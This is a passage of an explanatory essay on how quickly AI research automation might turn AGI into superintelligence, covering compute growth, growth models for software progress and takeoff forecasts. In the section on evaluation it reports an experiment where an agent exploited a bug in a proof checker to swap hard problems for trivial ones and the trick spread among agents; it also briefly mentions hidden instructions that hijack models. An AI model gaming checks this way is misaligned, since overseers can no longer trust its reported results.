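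Epoch AI's newer figures suggest this is somewhat high. Computing power per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, which matches the first factor. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, but this already includes the improvement in chips. It therefore implies that spending has grown about 1.7 times a year (2.5/1.49), rather than 2.5 times. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also supports a lower figure for spending growth. It reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or grown a little over 1.5 times a year. If better algorithms still contribute a factor of 3, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year.

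The figure for algorithms is much less certain. The efficiency of running a model determines how many copies fit on a given set of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and finds that this efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Estimates for training vary even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for the cost of catching up with an ability that some model already has. These studies don't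 all measure the same thing, but that explains only part of the spread.

Small differences in the annual rate become enormous over a decade:

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Copies after 3 years, per copy today | Copies after 10 years, per copy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' rounded figure | 10× | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Epoch AI's compute growth, algorithms 3× | 7.5× | 420 | 560 million |
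| Epoch AI's compute growth, Tadepalli's 2.5× | 6.25× | 240 | 91 million |
| Spending stops growing, chips 1.5×, algorithms 3× | 4.5× | 91 | 3.4 million |
| Epoch AI's compute growth, Gundlach's 1.6× | 4× | 64 | 1 million |

Some estimates are higher than any of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, because computing power would grow 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model would fall tenfold. They infer the tenfold fall partly from prices, which also reflect cheaper chips, so they probably count some of the hardware gains twice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the number of copies would grow almost 14-fold a year, although the 4.6 figure is based on only one year.

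The ten-year column is less reliable because it assumes that growth continues unbroken for a decade and that companies use all of it to run copies of the same system. In practice, they have used much of it to train and run better systems. The three-year column's assumptions are easier to accept, and even at its lowest figure, 10,000 AI researchers would become 640,000.

### New algorithms

Some improvements only make a system cheaper, without changing what it can do. Genewein and colleagues distinguish extensions of the current approach, such as letting a model keep learning after its release, from changes of paradigm, such as a new architecture or chips that work more like neurons. They think some extensions will be necessary even for AGI.

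They also attribute most past gains in efficiency to many small changes that add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, suggests instead that much of the gain depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000 unexplained. Further experiments suggested that much of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. The biggest example is the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations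 and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger.

If this is right, a few big ideas produced most of the algorithmic progress, and the factors for algorithms and compute are not independent. A laboratory whose computing power stopped growing would also make less algorithmic progress. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

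The best recent evidence for this route is the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. So the field has had two very large jumps in under a decade, but two events are too few to extrapolate a trend, and a third could come next year or in twenty years. A new paradigm might also bring its own bottlenecks.

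### Many AGIs working together

Even if every attempt to build a smarter individual system fails and AI stalls at about human level, superintelligence might still be possible, because organisations can do things that no single member could, such as design and build an airliner. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated companies that grow by starting more copies of their AI workers. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. AGIs could also coordinate through markets, using prices and auctions to decide who does what.

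There is still little direct evidence. Groups of agents can already run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical models gains much beyond doing several things at once. Human groups, by contrast, also benefit from members who know different things.

Tadepalli objects to the idea that enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Standard growth models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection is strongest against collectives of mediocre systems and weaker against copies of a system that matches the best experts, since that collective could have as many researchers of Radford's ability as its chips could run.

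Copies of Radford would still have to divide the work. The economist Phil Trammell observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that two teams who make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has the same problem when one experiment depends on the result of another. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that must be done one after another, a million researchers can finish it at most ten times as fast as one.

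Trammell also worries that copies share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI researchers to coordinate much better than people, since they can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Developers could eventually train them to think more differently from one another than people do. He concludes that the number of researchers who can work together usefully would probably increase in one large jump, and that a ceiling would remain. He proposes looking for that ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

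Until someone does this, the safest guess is that collectives will do best on work that divides easily, such as searching the Linux kernel for security flaws, where a thousand agents can read a thousand different files. They may help less with a problem that depends on one idea, although more attempts give more chances of finding it.

### AI that improves AI

The fourth route uses AI to do the work of the other three. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of this route and compare them with the ways humans became more capable.

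In the form that resembles genetic evolution, AI designs better code, network architectures, training methods or chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write programs and keeps the ones that score best on automatic tests. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly, and improvements to chip circuits that went into production.

One route is to train each AI system on better data produced by earlier ones, much as human culture lets each generation learn from what earlier generations wrote down. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. At each move it searched ahead for something better than its initial choice, then trained on the result so that its later initial choices improved. A laboratory can do something similar with a language model by letting it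 reason for a long time, keeping the good answers and training the next model to produce them more quickly.

The third form is better division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with all the books he needed. AI agents that specialise could similarly free up computing power, which the collective could use to run more specialists. Today this is the least developed of the three forms, because most "specialists" are the same general model with different instructions.

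There are signs that AI already speeds up AI research. Epoch AI examined contributions to the codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. The value of the coding agents' work that OpenAI researchers use has recently doubled roughly every month, but this measures use of the agents, not how much faster research goes. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research. There is no earlier case to show whether the process would accelerate or run out after a few rounds. Either could happen, depending on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the automated researchers improve.

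### Data, money and power

Governments or companies could deliberately slow all four routes. Genewein and colleagues list several other possible obstacles and say nobody knows which would only slow progress and which would stop it.

One obstacle is a shortage of data. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, and a model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. Filtering solves much of the problem wherever a computer can check the answers. For example, a proof checker can pick out the valid proofs from a million attempts, and a laboratory can then train a model on those. Computer-checked mathematics from 2026 suggests that a lack of human text is no longer a serious obstacle in that field.

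Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that what really runs short is outside confirmation that an answer is true. They also calculate how quickly unreliable surroundings ruin a long task. If each step of a six-step purchase works 90% of the time, the whole purchase works on the first attempt only

$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

of the time, and at 80% per step it falls to 26%. Their remedy is to train agents in commercial systems, where a cleared payment or an arrived shipment settles whether the agent succeeded. Both of them work for Alibaba, which runs systems of this kind, so some caution about the remedy is in order. The diagnosis fits the uneven results of 2026 well, because models do best where answers are easy to check and worse on office work, where they often aren't.

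Money and electricity look harder to get around. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other inputs. At Epoch AI's rate of five times a year, they would reach those limits around the end of 2030. Training costs have been growing 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise about 1,300-fold over the same period, for example from $100 million to $130 billion, and investors might stop paying before the power ran out.

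AI companies can pay for part of this from revenue, and better algorithms reduce the cost. But the results of 2026 have done little to remove this bottleneck. Annual growth in new computing capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage soon, especially for agents, which keep a lot of text in memory. Useful AI worsens the shortage by raising demand.

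### Paradigms, diminishing returns and new concepts

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement among researchers that the current approach, even with its multiple stages of training and extra reasoning time, isn't enough for AGI. The shortcomings they mention are made-up facts, instructions hidden in a document that can hijack a model, and the inability to keep learning after training. So far developers have reduced problems like these by adding to the approach rather than replacing it. The achievements of 2026 make it hard to argue that the approach has already reached its limit. But they provide much less evidence about learning on the job, which an AI would need in order to spend years on one problem.

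Research also tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are far easier to multiply than human ones. At tenfold annual growth in effective compute, an 18-fold increase takes

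$$\log_{10} 18 \approx 1.26 \text{ years}$$

or about 15 months, and at 7.5-fold growth it takes about 17. This is a strong reply as far as thinking is concerned, and it became stronger in 2026, when models began to solve research problems themselves. It is weaker for experiments, which cost computing power and take time however many researchers are waiting for the results. AI research may also be using up its easy ideas much faster than chip-making did. Tadepalli puts the growth in research staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4 times a year, which amounts to an 18-fold increase in under three and a half years, and some of that growth may have been necessary just to keep up the pace.

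Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, raises a more philosophical objection. His "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones, because that takes an agent that can connect symbols with the physical world through its own experience. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus or universal gravitation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence gives a related reason for doubt. People can take in and pass on information only slowly, so they have to compress the world into simple ideas, but a machine that can exchange vast amounts of data may never need to.

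The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because no individual human got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries and many experiments. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it learned to judge chess positions without studying human games, although its makers gave it the rules. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the broadest version of the claim, that AI can only rearrange what people already know, because the proofs contain arguments that specialists had looked for and not found. They don't refute the narrower version, since people had already posed most of these problems and defined the terms. A better test, proposed by Demis Hassabis, is whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity.

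Even if the barrier is real, it might limit each AI without limiting a large collective of them. Developers could also train systems on raw observations and let them run experiments. This part of AI progress would then move at the speed of laboratory science, because forming new concepts about nature would require waiting for chemical reactions to run and organisms to grow.

### Who marks the exam?

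Every route depends on telling better systems from worse ones. Developers need scores to decide which changes to keep, and an AI that improves AI needs them even more. But nobody has a test of *general* ability that works above human level. Experts can't reliably mark work they don't understand, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI progress is outpacing existing evaluations. High scores can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that its researchers tried six models on real tasks from their own organisation in November 2026. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard the researchers expect of an employee.

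The results of 2026 have weakened this bottleneck most in mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof that no human has read. But automatic checkers have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. An improvement process that relied on that checker would have rewarded the agents that cheated.

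AI can help build better tests. Systems can compete directly, as chess programs do, or one system can set problems for another. It is unclear how to combine such contests into a measure of general ability. The alternative is to judge an AI by open-ended results, such as new medicines or scientific theories that turn out to be right. These would be much more convincing than a benchmark score, but they can take years to confirm, and a developer choosing between two training methods needs an answer within days.

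## Would AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Other technologies also help to improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which engineers use to design the next chips. Progress in chips has still been steady rather than explosive, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. AI research differs because once AI does the work, every improvement in AI also enlarges the workforce. Progress would then accelerate if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

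### Two exponents

Economists usually study this with a model of research and growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, *S* stands for software, which doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system improves by an equally useful amount. *R* is research effort, and software improves at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

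The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among researchers. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. But λ is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's discoveries and get in each other's way. At 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, software that is four times better improves at half the percentage rate.

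As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire them and buy equipment. Software then settles into a steady growth rate at which the extra effort just makes up for the extra difficulty. If *g* stands for a growth rate, that happens when

$$\lambda\, g_R = \beta\, g_S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{g_S}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The returns to software research, *r*, are therefore the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

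Suppose that AI takes over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. The number of AI researchers those chips can run is proportional to *S*, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of software becomes proportional to *S* to the power λ − β, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter. The table shows three cases with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of three months.

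| β | *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First 1,000-fold improvement | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 22 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 50 months | 12 years | 33 years |

With β at 0.5, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

$$1 + 0.933 + 0.933^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.933} \approx 15$$

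That is 15 times the length of the first doubling, or a little under four years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. With β at 0.75, there is no singularity and progress gradually dwindles, though software still becomes a thousand times better in about four years.

No physical process could follow the accelerating curve to infinity. The 50th doubling would take three days and the 100th a little over two hours, which is too short to train a large model. Efficiency also has a limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator reason like a top scientist. Something the equation leaves out must therefore slow progress by the date at which the equation reaches infinity. The practical question is how much software improves before that happens.

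### One measurement and five adjustments

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of *r*. They start with what they consider the best data, Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. They then adjust this figure for a laboratory with fully automated research and a fixed supply of chips.

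| Step | *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Measured value for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes systems more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get the easy wins that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Some of the easy ideas are gone before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

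The adjustments nearly triple the measured value and then cut the result by 70%. Most of them rest on little evidence. For instance, Davidson and Houlden double *r* to account for better capabilities, choosing a factor between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. They are open about this and give *r* a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that *r* exceeds 1 follows from that range. If the median were 0.8 with the same spread, the chance would be about 40%.

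The evidence from language models is similarly ambiguous. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which puts *r* at 1. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. With the same growth in effort, efficiency gains of 1.5 and 10 times a year would give *r* values of about 0.4 and 2.1. "Effort" here also includes the computing power for experiments, so the relevant value of *r* would be lower if automation multiplied the researchers but not the chips.

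### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden also ask how much progress would follow full automation, which they define as a company being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They run their model many times with random values for three main quantities and count the results.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
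| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The immediate speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour (30 × 30), because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work and all share the same chips. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because less capable AI will already have made some of the easy gains.

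How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is largely guesswork. They suppose that training such a system takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. That alone leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of a hundred. They then allow for learning more efficient than the brain's, because a person sees little data for the size of the brain, spends only a small part of life studying any one subject, and has neurons that send signals slowly. In the simulations, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

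The simulations give a chance of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. The chances of the same progress happening in four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years of progress at the recent pace separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Software has to supply all of the progress in the simulations because the number of chips never grows. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

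It is striking how little these results depend on an explosion. If automation made software progress six times as fast and it then stayed at that pace, a year would bring exactly six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chance of a speed-up of at least six is

$$\frac{\ln(32/6)}{\ln(32/2)} \approx 60\%$$

Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a speed-up of at least 20-fold, which has a 17% chance. The full simulations give 57% for three years in one and 18% for ten. Apparently the runs in which progress later accelerates and the runs in which it slows down roughly cancel out. A large enough initial jump could therefore compress three years into one even with *r* below 1, so the size of that jump is the first assumption to question in the 60% estimate. It depends mostly on how much a huge number of researchers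 can achieve without more chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers learn a lot by training models and seeing what happens. According to Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million AI systems doing research had to share the same chips, each would have very little computing power for experiments.

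Davidson and Houlden assume that thought can partly make up for this. In their formula, effort is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power, so 900 times as much labour always gives 30 times as much effort (before any loss from overlap). There is no ceiling. But labour and experiments might fit together more like cooks and ovens. One simple formula for that case is

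$$R = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{L} + \dfrac{1}{E}}$$

where *L* is labour and *E* is computing power for experiments. If both start at 1 and *E* stays there, multiplying the labour by 900 raises effort only to 1.998, and even infinite labour can't raise it above 2. Ideas would go on getting harder to find while effort hardly grew, and the explosion would fail even if λ were larger than β.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test which picture is right. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in those years. If labour and computing power were strict complements, the companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on people, to stop labour from becoming the bottleneck. They didn't, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value of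 0 would mean that labour can't replace computing power at all, and any value above 1 means that it can do so fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A test that is informative about the largest models may itself have to be large, and such tests needed more computing power as the models grew. This change lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu lean towards this second estimate, which supports the bottleneck view. The data cover only four companies and include a lot of guesswork, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

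Researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would be only about 40% slower, and an AI workforce could run smaller tests, choose them more carefully and catch bugs before wasting a run. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capabilities stop rising once algorithms have outrun the available chips. They also suggest, however, that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their computing power kept growing. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for a different kind of improvement, though nobody knows how much they would find.

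The speedup from automation could also be temporary. Code that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. If AI is best at improvements with limits like this, progress may accelerate sharply for a while and then depend again on the parts of research that AI speeds up least.

### Loops that feed each other

Computing power would not stay fixed in practice, because AI can help design chips and the income it earns can buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add these effects to the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In this expanded model, several fields of research improve each other's productivity, and a growing economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

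Several feedback loops together can exceed the threshold for accelerating growth even when no single loop does. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises its own rate of improvement by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. If only one of them improved, its growth would slow, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each one's rate of improvement rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates. With more fields and unequal numbers, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects exceeds 1.

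In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This weakens the objection about experiments, since the supply of chips now grows with everything else, but new factories and power stations still take years to build even when they are fully funded. The singularity is the point at which a simplified economy reaches infinity, so the simulation is better evidence that small amounts of automation elsewhere can matter than that anything in particular will happen within six years.

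Work that AI can't yet do is another possible bottleneck. Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, which is like adding workers. Greater capability lets AI perform new kinds of tasks. If capability stopped improving, the added workers could only do the tasks already automated, and people would still have to do the rest. Consistent with this, Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

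Companies can also strengthen each other's feedback loops. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and the process amplifies itself when this ratio is above 1. If companies share their improvements, for example through publications, the ratio can be above 1 for the whole field even though it is below 1 for every company on its own. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an explosion under way across the industry.

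### The time one loop takes

The equation at the start of this section treats improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In reality, a laboratory has to come up with an idea, test it and train a new system before it has a better researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later essay from Forethought, calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that including it changes the mathematics a great deal.

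If a loop can never take less than, say, a week, there are at most 52 loops in a year. Each makes a finite improvement, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, whatever the value of *r*. A singularity requires loops that shorten quickly enough. Infinitely many loops would fit into two years if they took 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, but loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit into any finite time, because that sum grows without limit. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which each step takes half as long as the last. If AI researchers kept Moore's law going and their chips doubled in speed after two years, they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the sequence would end after four years.

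Growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued. After *t* months it would have grown by a factor of roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is extremely fast but finite at every date, though many people would take the first three months as a sign of a curve heading for infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this kind of growth the default expectation. Progress would speed up while automation shortened the loop, continue at a fast exponential rate once the loop could shrink no further, and finally level off.

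A minimum loop time also makes it harder to compress many years of progress into one. Three years of recent progress is a factor of 1,000 in effective compute, and ten years is a factor of 10 billion. If software has to deliver all of this in a year, each loop must produce a certain gain:

| Time per loop | Gain per loop for three years of progress | Gain per loop for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
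| 6 months | 32× | 100,000× |
| 3 months | 5.6× | 316× |
| 1 month | 1.8× | 6.8× |
| 1 week | 1.14× | 1.6× |

If the loop takes a month, three years of progress looks conceivable and ten looks very difficult. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which part of every software gain goes into faster training, and their results hardly changed. But in that version training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, so it doesn't test the effect of a fixed minimum training time.

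Real laboratories have many loops of different lengths. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, a new pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The short loops are the most likely to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. Even so, progress could be dangerously fast without a singularity, or any acceleration after the initial jump. If automation made everything happen ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress.

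### Extraordinary growth

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the intelligence explosion hypothesis. He argues that long periods of accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so people who predict them need strong evidence, and he doesn't find it in the philosophical arguments for the hypothesis. He also gives reasons to expect growth not to keep accelerating: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the computing power and software that produce it.

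The growth models already include most of this. β represents ideas getting harder to find, and the models account for slow steps and limited resources through the need for experiments and the ceiling on software. History supports Thorstad on β. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, existing knowledge has never made new discoveries easy enough for growth to accelerate without more researchers. The case for an explosion in AI therefore depends entirely on the additional feedback loop in which AI automates research, and nobody has yet seen that loop operate without people. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence seems fair for predictions that growth will accelerate through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against the prediction of three years of progress in one, because a single large jump could produce that.

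His doubt about intelligence itself is harder to answer, because most of these models measure efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that an explosion in *S* would strictly speaking be an explosion of labour. The essay still treats these models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

It is unclear what "slower" growth in intelligence would mean, because the answer depends on the measure. Chess programs' ratings, a common example, have risen roughly in a straight line over time. But the rating scale is logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Progress that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in odds. More importantly, efficiency can improve without a matching improvement in capability. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration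 is more likely in "narrow" capabilities, such as writing code and optimising algorithms, than in the broad ones that most of the economy depends on.

### What would settle *r*?

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three parts that someone could measure separately. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

$$r \times \frac{\text{gain in research effort}}{\text{gain in capability}} \times \frac{\text{gain in capability}}{\text{gain in efficiency}} > 1$$

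They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Past models suggest that the last factor is about 6.5, so multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. With *r* at 1, each point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out at

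$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too generous, and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

Different estimates could shift that conclusion in either direction. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI has already passed it. If the staff are only twice as productive, the gain per point is about 4%, which is below either threshold. The 9% also averages over more than a year in which AI's help grew quickly, so the latest models may add more per point. In tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

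AI companies have most of the missing data. To calculate *r*, outsiders would need to know how fast the companies' algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish these figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced. It seems possible to release all of this in summary form, although competitors would see it too.

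Spending data alone wouldn't show whether thinking can replace experiments. A company could test this by randomly giving some research teams more people and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but AI agents could stand in for the extra people. Asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper but give much weaker evidence.

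Even a precise value of *r* would describe only the present. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out a singularity, because the outcome also depends on how the process behaves beyond that range. A value of 1.3 that falls by 0.2 with each generation of models implies a very different future from a value of 0.9 that is rising. Repeated measurements would help distinguish these cases, especially if companies also reported how long each generation takes to train and how much that time is shrinking.

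## How long do forecasters expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take?

Nobody has measured *r* well enough to calculate how long a takeoff would last, so forecasters rely on rough models and judgement. Those who give numbers mostly expect it to take between a few months and a few years after AI takes over coding or AI research. Many of the best-known forecasts only give a date for AGI or something like it.

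### From "foom" to slow takeoff

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected a single project to find a good design for a self-improving mind, which would then go far beyond human level within weeks rather than years, a process he called "foom". He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to cities and spacecraft. Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge, far too much for a small team to assemble alone. He expected many companies to improve AI bit by bit and to buy or copy each other's advances, so none would get far ahead.

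Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the case for a "slow takeoff" in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would seem very fast to people living through it.

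In 2023 Tom Davidson turned this kind of argument into a model. It splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and uses the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do all of them. Research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson's median estimate for going from 20% to 100% was about three years, and his model put AGI in 2040. AI Futures reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that with newer data the same model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

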